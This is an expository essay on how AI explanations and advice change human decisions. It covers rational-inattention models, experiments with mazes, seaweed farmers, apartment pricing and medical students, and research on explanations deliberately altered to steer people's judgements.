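The first term is her expected score if she makes the best use of T. H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain she is about the features. The bracket is the average reduction in her uncertainty, and λ is the amount subtracted from her expected score per unit of reduction. She can choose any garbling of the features as T, so she can look closely, vaguely or not at all.

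In 2015, Matějka and McKay worked out how such a person behaves when she chooses from a list of actions. If the features are x, she takes action a with probability

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{q_a\, e^{u(a,x)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where u(a, x) is the expected utility of the action given the features, q_a is how often she takes that action overall, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all the q's are equal, this is the softmax rule of the misoptimizing agent, with λ as the temperature. The interpretation is different, though. The misoptimizing agent knows the right probability and slips, while the inattentive physician makes the best decision she can after an incomplete look.

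Suppose that in the small case attention costs 0.5 per unit of entropy (using natural logarithms). The physician incurs this cost if she studies the record, but not when she sees the prediction or the explanation.

| What she sees for free | Score | Cost of attention | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.681 | 0.059 | 0.622 |
| Prediction | 0.707 | 0.050 | 0.657 |
| Prediction and explanation | 0.728 | 0.022 | 0.706 |

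The prediction had no value for an agent who had to diagnose from it alone. Here the agent can choose which records to read, and the prediction raises her score because she can skip patients for whom the model predicts "no disease" and spend her effort on the others. With the explanation, she can also skip the patients with x1 alone. Her score improves with less than half the effort.

However, the explanation "x2" lowers her accuracy on patients with x2 alone from 66% without help to 45%. She starts out leaning towards "disease" and does not look hard enough to correct this.

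These gains depend on the explanation taking little or no effort to use. Suppose the explanation also had an attention cost of 0.5 per unit of entropy. Because it is a function of the record, learning the explanation reduces her uncertainty about the record by exactly as much as reading the same facts there. Reading the explanation first and then the rest of the record would take as much effort as going straight to the record, so the explanation would be worth nothing. If its attention cost were higher, she would ignore it. The whole benefit in this model therefore comes from what Guo and colleagues called an implicit assumption, that people can use explanations with less effort than features.

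### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They define *overreliance* as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations did not reduce it, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and her co-authors argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer.

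Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The maze determines all of this, so the path adds nothing for anyone who has solved the maze. Anyone else can use the path to check the suggestion without solving the maze, because following a path is much easier than finding one.

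The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Highlights made no difference to overreliance in the easy mazes (10 × 10 squares). In the hard mazes (50 × 50), they reduced overreliance by 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), and people chose the right exit more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes (25 × 25), but the credible interval for those mazes included zero.

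A second study compared the highlights with a written version of the same path ("left, left, up, right…"). An ideal agent would find the two equally informative. People overrelied on the AI more with the written version than with the highlights in both medium and hard mazes, and no less than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. This is the most direct evidence that the effort of using an explanation affects overreliance separately from the explanation's content.

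In a study of hard mazes with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent. Rational inattention predicts this, since raising the stakes has the same effect on behaviour as lowering λ. In another study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, which made the AI's mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

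Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the highlights so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, an advantage that few real explanations share. A list of SHAP scores for a wrong diagnosis may look just as reasonable as one for a correct diagnosis, in which case studying the list will not expose the error. The mazes show what happens when an explanation makes checking easy, but not how often explanations do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier null results arose because the explanations saved too little effort. Their example is reading-comprehension questions, where reading the explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effort in those earlier experiments.

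Their measure also counts some sensible behaviour as overreliance. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is right 80% of the time will accept all its wrong answers, yet this may be the best policy if checking takes more effort than avoiding the errors is worth. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines the appropriate level of reliance as that of a rational decision-maker. But that decision-maker processes information without effort, and explanations cannot change what she does. Neither measure shows whether people in the maze studies checked as often as they should have, given the effort it took.

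### When people do not know where to look

The inattentive physician in the small case knows how common each combination of findings is and what it implies. She is unsure only which combination this patient has. Her mistakes are therefore limited in size, because she could always have gathered complete information, and what she loses by looking less cannot exceed what she saves in attention.

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, dropped the assumption that people know what deserves attention. In their model, a farmer has many choices to make about a crop and learns only about the ones he attends to. If he starts out thinking one of them is unlikely to matter, he ignores it and never notices the evidence that it does. His losses can then far outweigh the effort of attending to it, so a summary of his own data could be worth much more to him than the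 effort it saves.

They tested the model with seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them after 35 to 40 days. The 489 farmers in the first survey had farmed seaweed for about 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best.

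Hanna and colleagues then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, the researchers sorted pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights, some outside the farmer's usual range, and varied the distance between pods. The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and recording. Each trial used around 300 pods.

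The trials suggested that the typical farmer in the first group could have raised his income by about 7% by moving from his average pod size to the best of the sizes he already used. In the second group, where the range of sizes was wider, the estimate was 38%. Hanna and colleagues projected these gains from the trials and did not measure income afterwards. The farmers were already close to the better of the two distances tested, which fits the model because they had noticed distance.

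The trial alone did not noticeably change the farmers' pod sizes relative to a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from his own plot, pointed out the best size and discussed it with him. About two months later, these farmers' pods were 7 grams heavier relative to the control group, whose pods by then averaged 95 grams. Pods had become smaller in both groups since the first survey, so the farmers who received tables had reduced theirs by less.

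The evidence for the 7 grams is weak. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between farmers. The change in the effect between the two follow-ups was clearer, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.015 in the two versions of the analysis. However, every farmer in the trials also received a summary, so some of the change could be a delayed response to the trial itself.

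The researchers calculated the summary table from measurements that the farmers had already seen, so a Bayesian with a perfect memory could have learned nothing new about his seaweed from it. In the sorted group, even the trial data were close to what a farmer produced every season without noticing. The effect was 11 grams in this group, compared with 2 grams (not statistically significant) in the group with set weights.

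But the researchers' focus on pod size was also a sign that someone else thought it mattered, which the farmers could not have calculated. This sign alone would probably not have persuaded many of them, since only about 10% said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a charity, while about 40% would respond to results from other plots. Hanna and colleagues also had to assume that taking part in the trial did not draw much attention to pod size, and that the trial data were not much easier to learn from than the farmers' ordinary experience. If either assumption is wrong, the trial alone should have had more effect than it did, so the farmers' failure to respond to the raw data is, if anything, more striking.

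Another possible reason the farmers didn't draw their own conclusions from the trial is that they knew the researchers would give them the results later. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that this weakened the incentive to work things out, although a farmer who thought pod size mattered could have used the knowledge in the meantime. The promise of a summary may therefore have led farmers to pay less attention to the trial.

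The farmers' table also differs from an explanation of one prediction, such as a highlight on a patient's scan. The table showed them a general relationship between pod size and yield, which is part of the information model. To discover a neglected feature as the farmers did, someone would have to see highlights for many patients and learn how those patients fared.

### Advice that replaces a person's own inquiry

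In the cases so far, help led the person to make better use of the information she had. She may also respond to help by looking at less information. Whether this makes her decisions worse depends on what she would otherwise have found.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a rationally inattentive person choosing between two actions when there are two possible states. A machine gives her accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which takes her no attention to process. In this model, the machine's input always improves her overall accuracy, though it can increase some kinds of error and even the effort she puts in.

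The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no diagnosis in which a correct answer is worth 1. Suppose the physician pays λ per unit of entropy for information about the disease itself. Whenever she is unsure enough to investigate, she continues until her probability of being right is

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1 + e^{1/\lambda}}$$

which is 88% if λ is 0.5. If she is already more than 88% sure, she does not investigate. So advice can stop her from investigating only by making her at least as sure as her own investigation would have done.

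For example, suppose 10% of patients have the disease. She answers "no disease" for everyone without looking, and is right 90% of the time. Then a machine correctly clears two thirds of the patients, which leaves a 30% chance of disease for the rest. She now investigates those patients, and her accuracy over all patients rises to 96%. But investigating takes effort, and she now wrongly tells about 1% of all patients that they are ill, a mistake she never made before. Boyacı and his co-authors find that the machine's input increases effort when the person is most short of attention, for instance under time pressure. She would have investigated from the start if doing so had taken somewhat less effort.

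Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are two states. The result holds for any finite list of actions, any payoffs, and any cost equal to the average reduction in a concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. With two states, a belief is a number between 0 and 1. If a person does not investigate, the value of her best action is a convex function of her belief. If she investigates, she stops at one of two beliefs, which replaces the stretch of the curve between them with a straight line. The resulting curve is still convex, so the average value after the advice is at least as high as the value before it.

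The guarantee fails with three states. In Chen, Lin and Huang's example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, one that treatment makes worse, or a severe one that treatment helps a lot. The payoff without treatment is always 0, and attention reduces the net payoff by 1 per unit of entropy.

| Condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
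|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Made worse by treatment | 0.6 | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, the physician investigates. Her decisions are worth 0.3 × 0.44 − 0.6 × 0.014 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.86 × 3, which is 0.364 when calculated from unrounded values. The effort of investigating reduces her utility by 0.244, leaving 0.120.

Now she has an AI that detects the severe condition without error. If the patient has it, she treats at once. If not, the patient has a one-third chance of the mild condition and a two-thirds chance of the one that treatment makes worse. Investigating further is no longer worth the effort, so she leaves the patient untreated. Her decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, or 17.6% less than before, but her net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she avoids the effort of investigating.

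Patients with the mild condition are worse off. She used to find many of them while looking for severe cases, and the chance of a severe case made looking worthwhile. With the advice, she no longer needs to look for severe cases, and finding the mild condition is not valuable enough by itself to justify the effort.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because the physician's utility includes her effort. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that advice never lowers net utility when the cost of attention is based on entropy, but they also give an example with a different cost function in which advice lowers both net utility and decision quality. They focus on decision quality because other people often judge a decision separately from the effort behind it, which they may not see. Whether the fall from 0.364 to 0.300 matters depends on what the cost of attention represents. If the physician uses the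 saved time to treat other patients, the trade may be worthwhile. If the cost reflects only how tedious she finds the work, she benefits but her patients are worse off.

An explanation can also harm a physician who only has to say whether a disease is present. The two-state result doesn't cover her, because it assumes that her attention cost depends on information about the disease itself. She studies a record, and many different records can be consistent with the disease. We can restate the example as a yes-or-no diagnosis by treating the three conditions as three kinds of record, with disease probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1. A correct diagnosis is worth 1, and attention to the record costs 1/3 per unit of entropy. The payoff differences between actions and the cost of attention are both one third of what they were, so she behaves exactly as before. Now suppose a program correctly highlights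 a finding that appears only in the third kind of record. The highlight is a function of the features, so it adds nothing for an ideal agent, who scores 0.90 with or without it. The inattentive physician interprets the highlight perfectly, but it lowers her diagnostic accuracy from 0.821 to 0.800.

Advice can also lead people to keep investigating but pay less attention to important distinctions. In an example from Chen, Lin and Huang, correctly identifying a patient in any of three serious categories is worth 30, and identifying one in a fourth, routine category is worth 5. Without advice, the decision-maker never answers "routine" and concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. When advice makes the routine category more likely for some patients, she answers "routine" for most of them. The average value of her decisions falls by less than 1%, from 4.594 to 4.567. Chen, Lin and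 Huang prove that this kind of loss requires at least four categories when the task is to name the right one, and that it cannot occur if all the categories are equally important.

More informative advice does not always solve the problem. In the treatment example, quality is 0.364 with no advice, 0.300 when the AI identifies severe cases, and 0.600 when it gives the complete diagnosis. Chen, Lin and Huang show that whenever some harmful advice exists, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that quality first falls and then rises. Advice lowers quality most when it is informative enough to discourage people from looking but cannot replace what they would have found.

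The theory describes what a rational person would do, and Chen, Lin and Huang did not test it in an experiment. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants decided faster when the AI agreed with them. This is consistent with people stopping their investigation early, but it does not show that more time would have led to better decisions. To test the theory, researchers would need to track which tests people order and which parts of the record they read, with and without the advice. Chen, Lin and Huang recommend that auditors of such systems do the same.

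### Cheaper advice and cheaper checking

Chen, Lin and Huang extend their model by assuming that understanding the advice takes effort too. The physician first decides how closely to study the AI's output, then how closely to study the patient, and each task has its own level of effort per unit of entropy. The researchers prove that reducing the effort per unit needed to study the AI's output can make her decisions worse.

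In the treatment example, studying the patient costs 1 per unit of information. If studying the advice costs more than that, she ignores it. By the data processing inequality, she can never learn more about the patient from the advice than she learns about the advice itself, so getting the same facts directly from the patient costs less. Her decisions are then worth 0.364, as they were without any advice. If the advice costs nothing to understand, she takes it in completely and stops investigating, and her decisions are worth only 0.300. In another of the paper's examples, some intermediate costs lead to even worse decisions. She then understands the advice only partly, but it still discourages her from investigating, so she learns little from either source.

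Chen, Lin and Huang conclude that making advice easier to interpret can reinforce changes in belief that reduce valuable inquiry. However, they model advice in general, as any signal about the state, and do not treat explanations separately. Their result fits well with an explanation that helps a physician understand what the AI has concluded. The highlighted paths in the mazes instead make it easier to check the answer against the maze, which is closer to reducing the effort needed to study the patient.

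The two kinds of saving have different effects. Suppose the price of studying the patient falls from λ to λ′, and nothing else changes. Let G and I be the value of her decisions and the amount of information she acquires at the old price, and G′ and I′ the same at the new one. Each choice is the best at its own price:

$$G - \lambda I \ge G' - \lambda I' \qquad \text{and} \qquad G' - \lambda' I' \ge G - \lambda' I$$

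Adding the two inequalities gives I′ ≥ I, and the second inequality then gives G′ ≥ G. So if all investigation becomes easier by the same proportion, a rationally inattentive person investigates at least as much and decides at least as well as before.

A highlight usually makes only one part of the scan easier to check, so the physician may shift her attention to that part and away from something more important. It may also reveal the AI's conclusion at a glance, which is enough to stop some people from looking further.

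## When does an explanation inform people, and when does it mislead them?

The inattentive physician may skip parts of a record, but she knows what each combination of findings implies. Guo and colleagues also describe an *uninformed agent*, who doesn't know how the features or the model's predictions relate to the state. Suppose she learns that a patient has x2, that the model predicts disease and that x2 contributed most to the prediction. She still thinks disease is as likely as not, because she can't tell whether x2 is a good reason for the prediction.

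An explanation helps her only if it gives her direct information about the disease. Suppose the program also reports that predictions with the explanation "none" have been right 90% of the time, those with "x1" 30%, and those with "x2" 60%. She then accepts the prediction after "none" and "x2", rejects it after "x1", and scores 0.70, compared with 0.60 if she followed every prediction. This is the ideal agent's score with the explanation alone, and she reaches it without knowing what x1 and x2 are.

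### What people need to know already

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen and colleagues use the term *task-specific intuitions* for whatever a person knows or believes about how features relate to outcomes, whether or not it is correct. They prove that if someone has no such intuitions and has already seen the prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone cannot improve that person's understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors. For a yes-or-no question, these amount to the same thing, because anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the answer.

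The proof adds one step to the redundancy result. A person without intuitions has nothing else to connect the explanation with, so she can do no better than follow the prediction. She and the AI therefore cannot achieve *complementary performance*, doing better together than either would alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but knows no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether that association is correct.

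The alien could find out, however, if someone told it the correct topic of each article afterwards. After enough articles, it would know how often the model is right when that string is highlighted, even without knowing what basketball is. The theorem therefore holds only if "intuitions" include any knowledge of how explanations relate to outcomes. Chen and colleagues recommend supplying such knowledge, for example by reporting the model's accuracy on cases where a certain word was important.

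People who have intuitions can use them to judge *relevance* (whether the model relied on the right features) and *mechanism* (whether a feature affected the prediction in the right direction). For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will doubt a prediction that a defendant will reoffend if the explanation attributes it to the defendant's education.

Readers can misjudge whether a highlighted word is relevant to a prediction. Chen and colleagues give "Chicago" as an example of a word that readers would consider irrelevant to whether a hotel review is fake. In the dataset they have in mind, it is a real clue, because the fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader who relied on her sense of relevance would reject correct predictions.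 But if she saw the word highlighted often enough, she might work out why and learn something about fake reviews.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each profile gave only age and education, one high and the other low. The participants saw a prediction and which attribute had mattered more. For 106 of them, the attributes were labelled "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't apply their intuitions about age and education. These participants agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, while those who saw the real names agreed with 54.32%.

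This doesn't show that the second group was better at finding errors. The researchers invented the profiles and predictions, so the experiment measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy. They also designed half of the predictions to conflict with the view that education raises income and matters more than age. Someone who ignored the AI and answered according to that view would have agreed with its predictions half the time.

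A comparison among the 70 participants who held the expected intuitions is more informative, because the predictions were the same and only the explanations differed. These participants agreed with 90.71% of predictions when the explanation named education, and with 83.57% when it named age, which made the model seem to predict a high income because someone was young. Some people therefore rejected a prediction that matched their own view because of the explanation given for it. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems, but it does show people judging explanations by what they already believe.

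### Do people have to be able to check the advice?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. The paper's main example is the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues with highlighted paths through mazes.

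Whether highlighted text is enough to verify an AI's answer depends on the task. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace confirms the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

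Even a poor AI can help a person who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that is right about only 10%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and classify the other images herself, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

An explanation has to suit the question. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would not help someone who has to say which of three exits is *closest*, but the shortest paths to all three would. They also think verification comes in degrees. For instance, highlighting 90% of a path might save enough work to be useful.

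They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together always outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern supports their theory, but they classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

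Guo and colleagues reply that explanations can help without containing direct information about the state. For example, the physician who notices only x1 scores 0.70 alone and 0.80 with the explanation, while the model scores 0.60, so the two achieve complementary performance. Yet she never verifies a diagnosis. Even a patient with both findings has a 10% chance of being healthy, and nothing in the record can show whether that patient is. The explanation helps because it is correlated with x2, the finding she overlooked.

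Fok and Weld could call this partial verification, since the explanation changes the probability that the prediction is right. But any explanation that improves a yes-or-no decision must change that probability for someone who has seen the prediction, so their claim is close to a truism if verification is defined this broadly. The small case is a counterexample if verification means a check that more or less settles the answer.

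The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues take verifiability to mean that an explanation directly contains information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A path through a maze doesn't contain such information, but it helps people who can see the walls and know the rules, so it is a good example of what Hullman calls unlocking information. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can reveal a fatal flaw, as when it shows that a model diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

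Researchers disagree about how much to expect from common explanations such as importance scores. Guo and colleagues show that these can help a person who has the right knowledge and the right gaps in it, while Fok and Weld claim that they rarely help enough for a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone. Both can be true, and only experiments can show how often people have the required knowledge.

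### Knowledge that the model lacks

A person may also have information that the model lacks. In an example from Fok and Weld, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure when they see snow, because they know the setting fails in snowy scenes. They don't need an explanation to do this. An explanation is useful when someone has relevant private knowledge but can't tell whether it affects a particular prediction.

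Suppose the physician in the small case learns that the laboratory mixed up two samples, so the x2 result in a patient's record is another patient's. The model still uses that result. The physician has not yet read the record and sees only the model's output.

With the prediction alone, she always answers "no disease" and is right for 60% of such patients. The explanation raises this to 65%, but she has to reverse her usual answers, saying "disease" after "x1" and "no disease" after "x2". The explanation "x1" means that the patient really has x1, while the true x2 is unknown, so the probability of disease is 0.6. The explanation "x2" reflects only another person's sample, so the probability stays at 0.4. A colleague who had not heard about the mix-up and read the explanations in the usual way would be right only 50% of the time.

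If the physician looked up x1 in the record herself, she would score 0.70 and not need the explanation. But private knowledge can completely change what the explanation means to someone who hasn't taken in the whole record.

### Plausible explanations for wrong predictions

An explanation can also mislead people about the information they already have, besides discouraging them from looking further. Fok and Weld point out that models often make mistakes for credible reasons. In the small case, this happens with every patient who has x2 alone. The model predicts disease and the explanation cites x2, which does make disease more likely, so the explanation passes the tests of relevance and mechanism. But the model wrongly treats one finding as enough, and the explanation does not reveal this.

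Suppose the physician who notices only x1 accepts any prediction whose explanation names a relevant finding. Both findings are relevant, so she accepts every prediction of disease. When the explanation is "none", she has no reason to disagree with "no disease". She now makes the same diagnoses as the model:

| Findings | Correct on her own | Correct if she interprets the explanation as a Bayesian | Correct if she accepts any relevant explanation |
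|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x1 only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| x2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **all patients** | **0.70** | **0.80** | **0.60** |

The whole loss comes from patients who have only x2. She used to diagnose them correctly 70% of the time, but only because she had overlooked the finding that misled the model. The same explanation can raise her score by 0.10 or lower it by 0.10, depending on how she interprets it. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because she is not updating as a Bayesian.

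### Do people notice a model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether describing how a model works helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment and the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula used either two of the features or all eight.

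The first experiment tested people on ten ordinary apartments and then on two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the unusual apartments, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who did not.

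Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the terms used earlier, the formula reduced the processed signal. This seems different from the physician's credulity. Two further experiments support this interpretation. When people had to estimate the price before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. And when a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the difference between people shown the formula and those shown the black box almost disappeared.

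The note was as redundant as the formula's output, since anyone could compare the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms on the screen. But it directed people's attention to the problem, which they had to find themselves when they had only the formula showing how the model worked.

Professional training may not be enough to prevent such oversights. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which explanations did not help them recognise that a model was biased. Biased predictions shown with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, but this figure includes the effect of the misleading predictions themselves.

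### Changing beliefs without new data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, offer a theory of how someone can change another person's beliefs by reinterpreting facts that both can already see. In their framework, a "model" is an account of how likely the data would be in each state. A persuader proposes such an account, and the listener finds it more compelling the better it explains the data. If h is the data and π_m(h | s) is the probability that account m gives to h in state s, the *fit* of the account and the belief it leads to are

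$$\text{fit}(m) = \sum_s p(s)\,\pi_m(h \mid s), \qquad p_m(s \mid h) = \frac{p(s)\,\pi_m(h \mid s)}{\text{fit}(m)}$$

The listener uses Bayes' rule correctly once she has chosen an explanation. Her mistake is to choose it because it fits data she has already seen, without asking whether someone constructed it to fit those data.

Suppose the physician knows that 40% of patients have the disease, and sees a record with x2 alone. Under the correct account, this record occurs in 18.75% of patients with the disease and about 29% of those without it. The account's fit is 0.25, since a quarter of all patients have x2 alone, and it gives a probability of disease of 0.3.

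Now a persuader claims that everyone with the disease has x2 alone and that no healthy person does. This false account has a fit of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is higher than the correct account's fit, so the physician becomes certain that the patient has the disease.

Such persuasion is limited because π_m(h | s) cannot exceed 1, so the new belief in a state cannot exceed p(s)/fit(m). If the false account had to fit better than a correct one with a fit of 0.8, it could raise the probability of disease to at most 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this trade-off, in which accounts that fit better change beliefs less. People who know the correct account can therefore still be badly misled when it fits poorly. This can happen with medical records, because even a correct theory of a disease gives a low probability to any particular set of results.

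Past cases offer some protection against a misleading account, because an account that has to fit many earlier cases is harder to invent than one that only has to fit a single case. For example, if the physician remembers just one healthy patient with x2 alone and counts that patient as part of the data, the persuader's account has a fit of zero.

In an appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into two parts. The *information component* is the gain from replacing the listener's original account with the true one, and the *framing component* is the change from replacing the true account with the one the persuader proposes. We can divide the credulous physician's loss in a similar way. Interpreting the explanation correctly would have raised her score from 0.70 to 0.80, so the information component is +0.10. She accepts the plausible story instead and scores 0.60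 rather than 0.80, so the framing component is −0.20.

The people who select and display explanations may well have a goal that leads them to tailor what they show, even though a program that computes SHAP scores does not. In a 2023 blog post, Hullman describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative settings from adversarial ones, such as when a company explains why it refused a loan. Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so the company can pick an explanation that is accurate by some definition but still hides what matters.

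### Explanations altered to steer people

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested how far someone could exploit this freedom. They recorded how 272 people responded to predictions with importance scores in four tasks: judging incomes, judging whether defendants would reoffend, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic content in text. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the features, the AI's prediction and the scores.

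With this network, the researchers could search for scores that would lead people to a chosen decision. The search started from random scores and repeatedly adjusted them to make that decision more likely. The only restriction was that the scores' total still had to support the AI's prediction. The researchers did not need access to the AI.

In one version, they tried to make people's decisions unfair. For example, they chose scores that would lead people to think that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not, or that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. New participants saw either these scores or genuine LIME or SHAP scores, alongside the same predictions. The altered scores significantly increased the gap between groups in false positives on the income and reoffending tasks, and in false negatives on the bias detection task. The evidence was weaker for toxic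 content.

These scores contained no information beyond the features, the prediction and a fixed theory of how people react, so an ideal agent would have ignored them. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Li and Yin inferred from these ratings that participants had not noticed anything wrong, but they did not tell participants that some explanations might be false.

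The same method can also improve decisions. A second version altered the scores to favour an answer that combined the AI's prediction with independent human judgements, and this answer was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered scores made people more accurate than LIME or SHAP did in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic content, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

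The helpful scores were no more faithful to the AI than the harmful ones. In effect, they gave people a second, better recommendation presented as an explanation of the first. Better decisions therefore don't prove that people have understood a model. The study also doesn't show whether any of these explanations were better than no explanation, because all the participants in these comparisons saw one.

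### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer even when no one intends to mislead. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) studied this with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could revise their answer. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw reasons for it, such as the symptoms that supported it. The advice was right in about 73% of cases.

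When the advice was right, students who saw reasons gave the correct diagnosis an average final probability of 93.7%, compared with 87.4% for those who did not. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 9.4% and 14.3%. Seeing reasons raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives these differences as 4.3 and 4.6 points, but only 6.3 and 4.9 are consistent with the overall gain of about 3 points that it reports.

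The largest effects depended on what the students had thought at first:

| First diagnosis | Advice | Probability given to the correct diagnosis, without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| wrong | right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| right | wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The reasons most helped students who were wrong at first and received good advice, and most hurt those who were right at first and received bad advice. Students in the second group were not well protected by their own knowledge. Even those who saw no reasons gave up most of their initial confidence, which had averaged 79.9%.

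The reasons may have given these students new information. GPT-4o can draw on medical knowledge that a student lacks, such as which disease a symptom usually indicates. An ideal agent would already have this knowledge, but a student could learn it from the explanation, or learn something false if the explanation is wrong.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate each student must have believed GPT-4o to be, assuming she updated as a Bayesian. Reasons raised this implied accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Reasons therefore mostly made students trust all the advice more, and the gap in trust between right and wrong advice grew only from 8.1 to 9.0 points. Showing probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation did not remove the harm. The calculation assumes that the advice is equally reliable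 for every case, which is doubtful because some cases are probably easier than others for both students and GPT-4o.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a system that combines several kinds of data. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. The explanations did not improve people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The paper suggests that they contained nothing to help people judge whether the advice was correct.

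People can become more accurate in this way without becoming more discerning. Suppose someone follows an AI in a randomly chosen share q of cases and relies on her own judgement in the rest. If the AI's accuracy is a and hers is b, her overall accuracy is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

An explanation that only raises q helps her if a is greater than b and harms her if a is less than b. The credulous physician lost accuracy because she was right for 70% of patients and the model was right for 60%. For the medical students, the 6.3-point gain and the 4.9-point loss would cancel out if the advice were right about 44% of the time. With less accurate advice, the same reasons would have done more harm than good.

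## How can the potential value of an explanation be measured?

Only an experiment can show whether an explanation helps real physicians or misleads them. Guo and colleagues recommend making two calculations before running such an experiment. The first is how much people could gain, at most, over the best fixed action by using the features better. The second is how much of that gain their decisions do not already achieve.

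### What the features could add

The *theoretic value* compares an ideal agent who sees the features with one who sees nothing:

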